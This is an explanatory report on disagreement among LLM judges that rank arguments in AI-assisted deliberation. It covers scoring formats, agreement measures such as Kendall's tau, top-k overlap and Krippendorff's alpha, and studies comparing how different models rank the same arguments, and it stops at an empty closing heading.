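# Disagreement among LLM judges that rank arguments in AI-assisted deliberation

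## LLM judges in AI-assisted deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which group members give one another reasons, weigh arguments and look for a decision they can justify to everyone it binds. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, distinguishes it from adding up preferences because people who deliberate are supposed to learn from each other, and some change their minds. Examples include citizens' assemblies and town halls. Public comment periods, in which a government agency invites written comments on a proposed rule, are deliberation in a weaker sense. In AI-assisted deliberation, an AI system sorts, summarises, ranks or moderates what people say. The system usually runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to answer written instructions (prompts) with text.

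Organisers bring in such systems because deliberation does not scale to large groups. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, report that a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 people. Even well-funded deliberative polls, which gather a representative sample for moderated discussion, stop at a few hundred. Anyone can contribute to an open comment period, but participants mostly state their views without responding to other people's, and officials struggle to extract much from large volumes of often duplicate text. Those volumes may well grow now that models can write comments. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on US regulations, notes a concern in government and the technology industry that AI input will overwhelm the systems that receive it.

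### What AI systems do in a deliberation

Some of the work in AI-assisted deliberation is moderation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, software that assigns people to rooms, manages who speaks, nudges participants to speak and moves each group through its agenda. More than 30,000 people deliberated on it between 2018 and 2025.

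Other systems condense what people have said. *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, by Google's Jigsaw unit, describes the unit's We the People project with the Napolitan Institute. Over 2,500 Americans discussed freedom, equality and other national questions in their own words, then voted on propositions that an AI system had drawn from all their conversations. Jigsaw reports that over 90% of them felt the summary represented their opinions.

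The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024, writes a statement on a group's behalf. One model drafts many candidate statements from the participants' opinions. A second predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system returns the winner of a simulated election, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains. The system therefore already uses ranking, but it ranks its own drafts by predicted approval.

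AI agents can also represent participants in a deliberation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviewed a person about how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities, then argued for that person's wishes in a discussion with other agents. The 746 people who tried this preferred it to giving their views to a single AI system, though most would rather have taken part themselves. The researchers had earlier run 5,947 such discussions with simulated people, varying the model behind each agent. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 brought the final budget closer to their person's wishes than agents on any of the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large did worst. These agents are advocates, not judges, but the result is early evidence that the choice of model can change the outcome of a deliberation.

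### Why ranking comes in

Summaries lose detail, so organisers often want people to see some of the original contributions. Nobody will read them all, so organisers have to choose which ones to show. Munich faced this problem in its participatory budget, in which residents propose projects for the city to fund, even though it used no AI judge. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) reports that residents submitted 1,043 proposals in 2025. The 459 that passed an admissibility check went online for people to like, and the 20 with the most likes went to the final vote. People who didn't scroll far down the page were unlikely to like the proposals there.

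A language model can do the sorting instead. Cosla, which maintains a public copy of Jigsaw's software for analysing consultations, documents a process in which a model extracts quotes from what participants wrote, and a further step scores each quote on attributes such as reasoning, personal stories and curiosity. By default, readers of the report first see the quotes scored as most constructive.

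Enríquez and colleagues list comment recommendation among the tasks AI can take on in a deliberation, and they hold that none of these tasks requires AI to make judgments on participants' behalf. This is plausible for a tool that asks people to reflect before they post, but hard to accept for ranking, because putting one comment above another is a judgment, and readers with little time will act on it.

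### Three ways to ask a model for a ranking

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, compare or rank texts, in this case arguments. The three common formats differ in how much text the model receives at once.

**Scoring one argument.** The model reads a single argument and returns a number. A prompt might run:

> Here is an argument for requiring a warrant before the police search someone. Rate its strength from 1 to 10. Reply with the number only.

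The operator scores every argument this way and sorts the scores, so *n* arguments take *n* calls to the model. Sternlicht and colleagues used the format in *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where LLM judges rated whole debate speeches and the researchers compared the ratings with those of 15 human annotators per speech. The format is easy to run on a large scale, and new arguments can be added without rescoring the old ones. Its weakness is that a model may give many arguments the same score. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), which tested judges on replies to hateful posts, many models gave every reply the same score, so the replies could not be ranked. Where models did vary their scores, scoring could work clearly better than comparing replies two at a time.

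**Comparing two arguments.** The model reads a pair and picks the better one:

> Which of these two arguments is stronger, A or B? Reply "A", "B" or "Tie".

A set of *n* arguments has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs, but judging a sample of them is often enough. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 pairs. Including every pair within each topic would have required at least nearly 40,000. Some studies, such as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which examines moral argument by language models, present every pair to the judge twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time. This doubles the number of comparisons.

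A pile of verdicts on pairs is not yet a ranking. Ocampo and colleagues turn one into the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that also serves for rating players from the results of their games. It gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ and assumes that argument *i* beats argument *j* with probability

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the verdicts and ranks the arguments by strength. Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as one win for each argument.

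**Ordering the whole list.** The model reads everything at once and returns the complete order:

> Below are 40 numbered arguments about police searches. Rank them from strongest to weakest. Return each number exactly once.

In direct ranking, a model ranks the whole list of arguments in a single call, provided that the list fits into one prompt. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues used this format in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025). They gave models debates as plain lists of arguments, without marking which argument attacked or supported which, and told them to rank the arguments by how acceptable each was. In *GRASP*, a study of how consistently models rank debate arguments, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) describe a single verdict on the entire debate as the most common current practice.

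The difference in the number of calls grows quickly with the number of arguments. The table gives the number of calls for 40 arguments, the size of the larger debates that Misra and colleagues used. It also gives the number for 300 opinions, as many as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected on each of its ten policy questions.

| Format | Calls for *n* arguments | 40 arguments | 300 opinions |
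|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one | *n* | 40 | 300 |
| Comparing two | up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 780 | 44,850 |
| Ordering the list | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because the amount of text the model reads also matters. Scoring and list ordering both show the model each argument once, so they process about the same amount of text, apart from repeated instructions. A full set of comparisons shows the model each of the 300 opinions 299 times, although these calls are independent and can run at the same time. An organiser with thousands of comments and a small budget would still have reason to prefer scoring them singly or submitting them as one list.

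### What "strongest" leaves open

All three example prompts are about argument strength, but none defines it. Argumentation theorists distinguish at least three kinds of quality. Ocampo and colleagues, following a widely used scheme by Wachsmuth and others, describe them as follows.

- Logical quality, or cogency: the premises deserve belief, bear on the conclusion and are enough to draw it.
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: the argument can persuade its audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting tone and good arrangement all contribute.
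- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the disagreement. The audience can accept it as a contribution, it moves the discussion on, and it deals with counterarguments.

These can come apart. Take three arguments for requiring search warrants. One is a tight inference from the purpose of the law. Another is a man's account of eleven police stops in a single year. The last answers the other side's best objection, that warrants cost the police time they do not have. Now imagine three judges who agree on every mark out of ten, but who each let a different kind of quality count for 60% of the total and the other two for 20% each. (The marks are invented.)

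| Argument | Logical | Rhetorical | Dialectical | Total, logic at 60% | Total, rhetoric at 60% | Total, dialectic at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from the law | 9 | 4 | 5 | **7.2** | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Account of police stops | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5.6 | **7.2** | 5.2 |
| Reply to the objection | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | **7.6** |

The judges agree on every property of every argument, but each picks a different winner. A language model that ranks a list does not write out such a table, so any weights it applies stay hidden.

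The weights also favour some speakers over others. Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, separate the classic virtues of deliberation, such as rationality and civility, from a second group that includes emotion and storytelling. They used a language model to label 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the social network X. Public speakers mostly wrote civilly and rationally, while other users showed more humour, negative emotion, incivility and engagement with each other. A judge that gives more weight to the classic virtues would presumably rank public speakers higher and other users lower.

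A more careful prompt can narrow the question. Ocampo and colleagues ask about one kind of quality at a time, which takes three times as many calls and produces three rankings where the organiser may want one. The judge in *Consistency Is Not Validity* has to go through fifteen dimensions of quality before it decides which of two arguments shows better reasoning. Misra and colleagues tried a list-ordering prompt that names logic, impact and relevance as criteria but does not set their weights. Another of their prompts tells the model to mark down fallacies, reward high stakes and, between similar arguments, prefer the one with more nuance or detail. Both prompts are sensible, but they set different standards, and the judge has to supply any weights that a prompt leaves out.

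In the software that Cosla documents, the operator sets the scoring model in a command, and the examples include a Gemini model from Google and a GPT model from OpenAI. The operator can switch models without changing anything else in the consultation, but different models tend to rank the same arguments differently, even with the same prompt. In one debate of twenty arguments that Misra and colleagues use as an illustration, Llama 4 Scout ranked an argument for requiring search warrants fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked it seventh, and GPT-5.2 Chat ranked it last.

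## How agreement between two rankings is measured

One model may rank an argument fifth and another rank it last even when their rankings are otherwise similar. Researchers therefore compare the two complete lists and compute a number for how well they agree. Misra and colleagues report four such numbers: Kendall's tau, swap distance, Spearman's rho and top-k overlap. The same two lists can look much more alike on one of these measures than on another.

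One small example can illustrate all of these measures. Judge 1 ranks five arguments A B C D E, strongest first. Judge 2 ranks them C A B E D, which puts C first instead of third and swaps D and E.

### Counting pairs: tau and swap distance

Five arguments form ten pairs. The judges order seven of these the same way and reverse three: A and C, B and C, D and E. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the share they reverse. With *P* pairs in the same order and *Q* reversed, among *n* arguments,

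τ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Here tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

Swap distance is *Q*, the number of reversed pairs. It is also the smallest number of exchanges between neighbours that turns one list into the other. In the example, C passes B, C passes A, and D and E change places, so the swap distance is three. Longer lists have more pairs to reverse, so researchers often divide *Q* by the total number of pairs to make debates of different sizes comparable. In the example, this gives a normalised swap distance of 0.3. Forty reversed pairs are about 5% of the 780 pairs in a debate of 40 arguments, but 21% of the 190 pairs in a debate of 20.

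Tau and normalised swap distance contain exactly the same information. If neither judge has ties, every pair is either in the same order or reversed, so the two shares add up to 1. Subtracting one from the other then gives

τ = 1 − 2 × swap distance, or swap distance = (1 − τ)/2.

Misra and colleagues report both tau and swap distance, but each swap distance can be calculated from the tau beside it, to within rounding. Any method that improves tau therefore also improves swap distance, so the swap distances add no evidence.

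People who evaluate machine translation report the same agreement as "pairwise accuracy", the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives the relation τ = 2 × accuracy − 1. The two judges above have a tau of 0.4 and therefore a pairwise accuracy of 70%, which sounds a good deal better but describes the same agreement.

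### Measuring how far arguments move: rho

Spearman's rho is the correlation between the rank numbers that the two judges give to the same arguments. If *d* is the difference between an argument's two ranks, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

C moves two places and the other four arguments move one place each, so the squared differences sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. Rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Rho and tau both range from −1 to 1, but their values can't be compared directly. This pair of lists has a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.4, and the higher rho doesn't mean closer agreement because both describe the same lists.

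Squaring makes one long move count for more than several short ones of the same total length. Suppose a third judge orders the arguments A B E D C. Judge 2 put C first and judge 3 puts it last, while their ranks for each of the other arguments differ by only one place. The squared differences sum to 20, so rho between these two judges is exactly 0. Tau is still 0.2, because they reverse only four pairs, all involving C. Readers concerned about a single argument falling from top to bottom may therefore prefer rho. Tau is better for measuring how often two judges would disagree about which of two arguments is stronger.

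### Comparing the shortlists: top-k overlap

Tau and rho use the whole list, although participants may only ever read the first few arguments. Top-k overlap compares just those. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the sets of arguments that the two judges put in their first *k* places,

top-k overlap = (number of arguments in both *T*₁ and *T*₂) / *k*.

Judges 1 and 2 choose different winners, so their top-1 overlap is 0. One judge's top two are A and B and the other's are C and A, so their top-2 overlap is 1/2. Their top three contain the same arguments, so their top-3 overlap is 1. The order of arguments within the shortlist does not affect the overlap.

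Judge 3 agrees with judge 1 about A and B but reverses the order of the other three arguments, so the measured agreement between them can depend heavily on which measure is used.

| Measure | Judges 1 and 2 | Judges 1 and 3 | Average for random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Normalised swap distance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
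| Top-2 overlap | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |

Judge 1 agrees equally well with judges 2 and 3 by tau and rho. If an organiser shows people two arguments, replacing judge 1 with judge 3 leaves the shortlist unchanged, but replacing judge 1 with judge 2 changes half of it. If the organiser shows three, judge 2 is the replacement that leaves the shortlist unchanged. A researcher who chose *k* after seeing the results could make judges 1 and 2 appear to agree completely or not at all. It is better to set *k* in advance to the number of arguments that people will see.

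### What chance would produce

The last column of the table is needed because the measures have different average values when judges order arguments at random. Two such judges agree on half the pairs on average, so tau averages 0. Rho also averages 0. Top-*k* overlap averages *k*/*n*, because each argument in the first judge's top *k* has a probability of *k*/*n* of being in the second judge's top *k*.

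For the top 3 of 40 arguments that is 0.075. For the top 5 of 20 it is 0.25, more than three times as high. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore more impressive in the first case than in the second. One way to put them on the same footing is to ask how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judges have covered:

(overlap − *k*/*n*) / (1 − *k*/*n*).

Corrected for chance, an overlap of 0.5 becomes 0.46 for the top 3 of 40 and 0.33 for the top 5 of 20. Raw overlap always reaches 1 when *k* equals *n*, even if the judges' rankings are unrelated, so part of any rise in overlap from the top 3 to the top 5 comes from the larger *k*.

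Chance levels are averages, and random rankings of a short list often score far above or below them. Of the 120 possible orders of five arguments, 29 reverse three pairs or fewer when compared with judge 1's order, so nearly a quarter of random rankings would match judge 1 at least as well as judge 2 does. Scores vary less by chance in longer lists. The standard deviation of tau for unrelated rankings is about 0.41 with five arguments, 0.16 with twenty and 0.11 with forty. A tau of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of agreement with five arguments, but it would be very unlikely to occur by chance in one debate of forty. Even in that longer debate, two judges with a tau of 0.4 would order 30% of the pairs differently, and an organiser could not treat them as interchangeable.

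### Ties

The formulas above assume that no judge ties two arguments. A judge that scores arguments one at a time often gives several the same score, and the software then has to order them. If two judges give all five arguments 7 out of 10, and the software leaves tied arguments in order of submission, the two rankings are identical and tau is 1, even though neither judge scored any argument above another.

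*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) found this problem in search engine rankings, 72% of which contained ties. Breaking the ties by document number inflated the similarity scores because it put tied documents in the same arbitrary order in both rankings. Breaking them at random avoids the inflation but adds noise.

Two versions of tau deal with ties directly. Tau-a counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor reversal and still divides by all the pairs, which gives the average result of breaking ties at random. Corsi and Urbano recommend this approach for comparing a ranking with a reference. Tau-b, which suits two judges of equal standing, corrects for the information lost to ties:

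τ_b = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*N* − *t*₁)(*N* − *t*₂)),

where *N* is the total number of pairs and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the numbers of pairs that each judge ties. If judge 2 had tied A and B, then *P* would be 6, *Q* would be 3, tau-a would be 0.30 and tau-b 0.32. The simple conversion between tau and swap distance no longer holds in that case. A study of single-argument scores should therefore name the version it uses and give the number of ties.

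### More than two judges

With *m* judges there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. The usual approach is to compute a measure for every pair and average the results. Misra and colleagues do this within each debate, where six judges make fifteen pairs, and then average over debates.

An average can hide the pattern of disagreement. Suppose six judges form two camps of three, with identical rankings inside each camp and a tau of 0 between camps. Six of the fifteen pairs have a tau of 1 and nine have a tau of 0, so the mean is 0.4. Six judges who all differ moderately from each other could have the same mean. In the first case an organiser has to choose between two rival orders, and in the second there may be one rough order with noise around it. Publishing all fifteen values would distinguish the cases. (Distance from a consensus ranking, another approach, picks out the judge farthest from the group.)

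Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, measures the agreement of the whole panel at once. Add up the ranks that each argument *i* receives from all the judges, and call the sum *R*ᵢ. If the judges agree, some arguments collect very low sums and others very high ones. If they do not, the sums bunch together. W compares the actual spread with the largest possible one:

W = 12 Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

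where *R̄* is the average sum. The three judges in the example give A, B, C, D and E rank sums of 4, 7, 9, 13 and 12. Their average is 9, the squared deviations total 54, and W is 12 × 54/(9 × 120) = 0.6.

This figure is easy to misread, because W runs from 0 to 1 and chance is not at 0. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the relation between W and the average rho over all pairs of judges. Solved for the average, it is

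mean ρ = (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1).

For the three judges this is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, the average of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. When the mean rho is 0, W equals 1/*m*, so it is about 0.5 for two judges with unrelated rankings and about 0.17 for six. Interpreting a W of 0.5 therefore requires knowing the number of judges. Mean rho is easier to compare between panels of different sizes.

W can also be fairly high when one judge agrees with none of the others. Legendre treated four species of mite as judges, each ranking ten sampling sites by how abundant it was there. W was 0.44, and a test on all four rejected the hypothesis that their rankings were independent. He then tested each species separately by shuffling its ranks many times while leaving the others unchanged. If a judge agrees with the group, shuffling its ranks should lower W. For two of the four species the effect was not statistically significant,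 and one of those two had a rho of about zero or below with each of the other three. The same test would work on a panel of language models.

Legendre also restricts W to judges who are all meant to assess the same general property. Argument rankings may not meet this condition, because one model may rank by logic and another by persuasive force. The formula still gives a value in that case, but a low value may mean that the models assessed different properties.

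### Giving more weight to the top

Tau gives a swap between first and second place the same weight as one between 31st and 32nd, although the swap at the top usually matters more to readers. For this reason, *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses rank-biased overlap (RBO) instead of tau in a machine-learning problem where only the best few items in a ranking are used later. Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced RBO for lists such as search results in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (2010).

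RBO takes the top-k overlap at every depth, first place, first two places, first three and so on, and averages the results with weights that shrink on the way down. With *A_d* for the overlap at depth *d*,

RBO = (1 − *p*)(*A*₁ + *pA*₂ + *p*²*A*₃ + …).

The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. At *p* = 0.5, the first overlap gets half of the weight, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. If overlap counts as complete from fifth place on, RBO is then 0.36 for judges 1 and 2 and 0.94 for judges 1 and 3, whereas tau was 0.4 for both pairs. At *p* = 0.9, the RBO values are 0.84 and 0.95, because most of the weight lies at depths where both lists contain every argument. The value of *p* therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as that of *k*. RBO also works when the two lists contain different items, which helps if a model leaves some arguments out of its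 ranking.

For a shortlist of fixed length, such as five arguments on a ballot page, top-k overlap at that length is the most direct measure, and a study that reports only tau omits the result its readers need most. RBO suits a long page that people read from the top until they lose interest. Tau is a sensible choice when the whole order will be used, for instance to divide arguments among discussion groups by rank, and rho can supplement it if large differences in rank are a particular concern.

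### Agreement on labels and scores

Some judges sort comments into categories, such as relevant or irrelevant, or mark arguments as passing or failing a standard, instead of ranking them. The simplest measure for these judges is percent agreement, the share of items to which two judges give the same label. It is misleading when one label is rare. If two judges each mark 10 of 100 comments as irrelevant, and only 5 of those comments are the same, they agree on 90% of the comments, but each judge marked as relevant half of the comments that the other marked as irrelevant.

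Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected from how often each judge uses each label,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In this case, two judges labelling at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comments, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. But when a label is rare, kappa can change a lot if a few verdicts change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to metrics for medical data, describes the version of kappa for several raters as unstable on imbalanced data even when observed agreement is high. Kappa is safest to report alongside the raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

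Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges, to missing verdicts and to numerical scores:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical scores, alpha usually measures disagreement as the squared difference between them, so it falls when one judge is merely harsher than another. If one judge scores three arguments 6, 7 and 8 and another scores them 8, 9 and 10, their rankings are identical and rho is 1, but alpha is 0. This difference matters if an organiser shows every argument that scores 8 or more, because one argument would qualify under the first judge and all three under the second. It can be ignored if the organiser shows only the highest-scoring arguments.

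Computing both alpha and rho can therefore help distinguish differences in harshness from disagreement about order. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score 200 outputs on each of several measures. Alpha and mean rho were nearly equal, at 0.42 and 0.43 on the measure with the least agreement. Mean rho would have been high if the judges had differed only in harshness, so they disagreed about which outputs were better. Only one measure passed the conventional minimum alpha of 0.67, and its alpha of 0.68 was still below 0.80, the usual mark of good reliability.

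Whichever formula a study uses, the result depends on what it counts as one item. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) asked nine models to give verdicts on moral dilemmas and then defend them against critical questions. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, marked each defence on several criteria, some of them separately for every question. The judges disagreed on whether a criterion had failed at 666 of 72,587 score points, which gives an agreement rate of 99.1%.

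But each defence, which the study calls a cell, contained about 21 score points on average, so the judges had many chances to differ. They differed on at least one point in 10.4% of all cells. These cells were concentrated in two of the nine models, Llama 3.3 (30.3% of its cells) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29.0%), compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.4. Llama's figure is high partly because the model often did not follow the required answer format, which left the judges marking badly divided text.

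Rare failures also inflate the 99.1%. On relevance, for example, every model failed less than 0.5% of the time. Two judges who each failed 0.5% of the points at random would agree on 99% of them, with a kappa of 0. Whole cells are the unit that matters to anyone who has to accept or reject a defence as a whole. The judges agreed on 89.6% of cells, and 18.2% of cells failed. If both judges failed cells at the same rate, chance agreement would be about 70% and kappa about 0.65, which is reasonable agreement but far less reassuring than 99.1%.

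## How differently models rank the same arguments

Misra and colleagues had six models rank every argument in the same lists to measure how much a ranking depends on the judge. The lists came from StructDebate, a set of 7,000 machine-written arguments that they built for the study. On average, two judges disagreed about the order of roughly a third of argument pairs.

### The StructDebate experiment

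The arguments support or oppose 50 motions from Debate-Data.io, a public collection of debating topics. The motions include abolishing the minimum wage, imposing carbon tariffs on imports and banning facial recognition in public spaces. Five models wrote the arguments: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and Mistral Small Creative. Each request specified a side and one of six themes (economic, legal, moral, political, social or technological). The instructions required plain, analytical prose without lists, citations, quotations or metaphors, so the arguments probably differ less in style than people's comments would.

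The set contains a pool of 40 arguments for each motion and 250 turn-by-turn debates, five per motion. The models wrote the pool arguments independently of one another, in two or three sentences each. In each debate, a model argued both sides over ten turns with the earlier turns in view, and produced 20 arguments about twice as long as those in the pools.

The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi. None of them had written any of the arguments, although OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied both a writer and a judge. Each judge ranked every list directly, in a single call. Misra and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. The lists were short, averaging under 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their length is unlikely to explain the judges' disagreement.

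The fifteen pairs of judges give 750 comparisons of rankings for the pools and 3,750 for the debates. The table shows the averages, along with the levels expected by chance for lists of each length.

| Measure | Pools of 40 | Chance | Debates of 20 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.337 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Normalised swap distance | 0.331 | 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.5 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.425 | 0 | 0.380 | 0 |
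| Top-3 overlap | 0.385 | 0.075 | 0.410 | 0.15 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.417 | 0.125 | 0.474 | 0.25 |

Swap distance shows that two judges ordered about a third of the pairs oppositely, or about 258 of the 780 pairs in a pool and 66 of the 190 in a debate. Random ordering would give half. The judges' criteria for a strong argument overlap somewhat, since tau would not average 0.3 over so many comparisons by chance, but the overlap is small. In a single debate of 20 arguments, a tau of 0.309 is less than two standard deviations above the value expected from unrelated rankings.

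Judges disagree about the best arguments as well as those in the middle of the list. If two judges each choose three arguments from a pool, their shortlists have 1.2 arguments in common on average, or about two if each chooses five.

The overlap figures are higher in the debates than in the pools because the debates have shorter lists, whose top items overlap more by chance. Corrected for chance with the formula from the previous section, top-3 overlap is 0.34 in the pools and 0.31 in the debates, and top-5 overlap is 0.33 and 0.30. These values are almost the same as the taus, so the judges agreed about as weakly on the shortlist as on the whole order, and slightly less in the debates than in the pools.

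### Why the figures by theme look better

Misra and colleagues also compared rankings within each theme, such as how two judges ordered only the economic arguments. For direct ranking, the overlaps are much higher within themes. Top-3 overlap ranges from 0.63 for technological arguments to 0.82 for social ones, and top-5 overlap ranges from 0.85 to 0.98.

These figures are inflated because each theme has so few arguments. Forty arguments spread over six themes leave about seven per theme, and twenty leave three or four. Two judges who rank seven arguments at random will share 43% of their top three on average. With four arguments they will share 75%, and with three they will always share all of them. If a theme has only four arguments, a top five includes all of them, however the judges rank them.

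Swap distance does not have this problem, because its chance level is 0.5 for a list of any length. Within themes it is between 0.30 and 0.35, about the same as for the complete lists. So two judges are about as likely to disagree about the order of two economic arguments as about the order of an economic argument and a moral one. This is evidence against the idea that judges disagree mainly because some prefer moral arguments and others economic ones. If that were so, they would agree much more within a theme.

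### What the experiment leaves open

The arguments are all machine-written in the same plain style and to the same length, so many are probably about equally good and therefore hard to rank. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites work by Brocai and Becker, which found that when models rank texts, their disagreements concentrate on pairs of similar quality. A real consultation also collects one-line remarks, abuse and comments on the wrong topic. Judges would presumably all rank these at the bottom, which would raise tau for the whole list but do little to improve agreement on a shortlist, where the choice is still among good arguments.

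The judges are models from 2025, and most are small, cheap versions. An organiser with thousands of comments may well choose such a model to save money, but the results may not apply to the largest models or to later ones.

Misra and colleagues report no repeat runs of the same judge on the same list, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement is within-judge noise, the variation in one model's verdicts when it is asked the same question again. A temperature of 0 reduces this noise but does not always remove it. The amount of noise can differ greatly between models. Ocampo and colleagues asked twelve models to make each comparison of two arguments three times, at a temperature of 1. Most models nearly always repeated their answers, but for Mistral-22B, Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs never exceeded 0.16.

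Finally, no people ranked the same lists. The experiment can show that the judges differ, but not which judge's order people would accept or whether people would agree with each other more than the judges do.

### Twelve models on arguments written by people

Ocampo and colleagues fill part of this gap by having twelve models repeat comparisons that crowdworkers had already made among 1,271 arguments from an online debate portal. The models all have downloadable weights and range from 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry method to turn both the human and the model verdicts into rankings.

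Llama-70B came closest to the human rankings of the models tested, using a prompt that included three comparisons on the same topic with their human verdicts as examples. Its tau with the human rankings was 0.327, averaged over logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, and its rho was 0.477. The researchers then used this version as a second reference and measured how closely the other models matched its rankings. The table gives the results for prompts without examples.

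| Model | Tau with the best Llama-70B version | Tau with the human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Olmo2-32B | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Command-R-104B | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Command-R-7B | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Olmo2-7B | −0.02 | −0.02 |
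| Mistral-22B | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The other eleven models have an average tau of 0.32 with Llama-70B, close to the StructDebate figures, but individual models range from fairly good agreement with it to none. Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B order about 18% of pairs oppositely, not much more than the 14% that Llama-70B itself orders differently when the examples are left out. Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B produced rankings unrelated to any other model's, and both tended to answer "B" whichever argument was in that position. Such a model hardly compares the arguments at all, but an organiser could mistake its disagreement with the others for an unusual standard of what makes a good argument.

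Every model except those two agrees more with Llama-70B than with people. Noise in the human rankings may partly explain this. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we can't tell from the data set how often two crowdworkers would have agreed.

The study also reports Cohen's kappa between each model's verdicts and the human ones, but it did not use the usual formula, so the values cannot be read on the usual scale. Kappa should be about 0 for a judge that answers at random, but the study's random baseline scores 0.286. A baseline that always answers "A" should score exactly 0, but it scores between 0.41 and 0.44. The 0.493 reported for the best version of Llama-70B therefore does not support the study's description of it as moderate agreement.

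The raw agreement allows a rough correction. Llama-70B gave the same answer as the crowdworker in 52.9% of comparisons. The crowdworkers chose A about 47% of the time, B about 40% and a tie in the rest. If Llama-70B gave each of the three answers as often as the crowdworkers did, chance agreement would be about 40%, and the ordinary kappa would be

(0.53 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.2.

Ocampo and colleagues suggest that models which differ from Llama-70B but still agree with people may assess argument quality in a different, possibly accurate way. Poor judging is a simpler explanation, at least for the models furthest from Llama-70B. Mistral-22B seems to agree with people, with a reported kappa of about 0.38 against the human verdicts, but always answering "A" would score higher, and its rankings have no positive correlation with the human ones.

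### Do larger models agree better?

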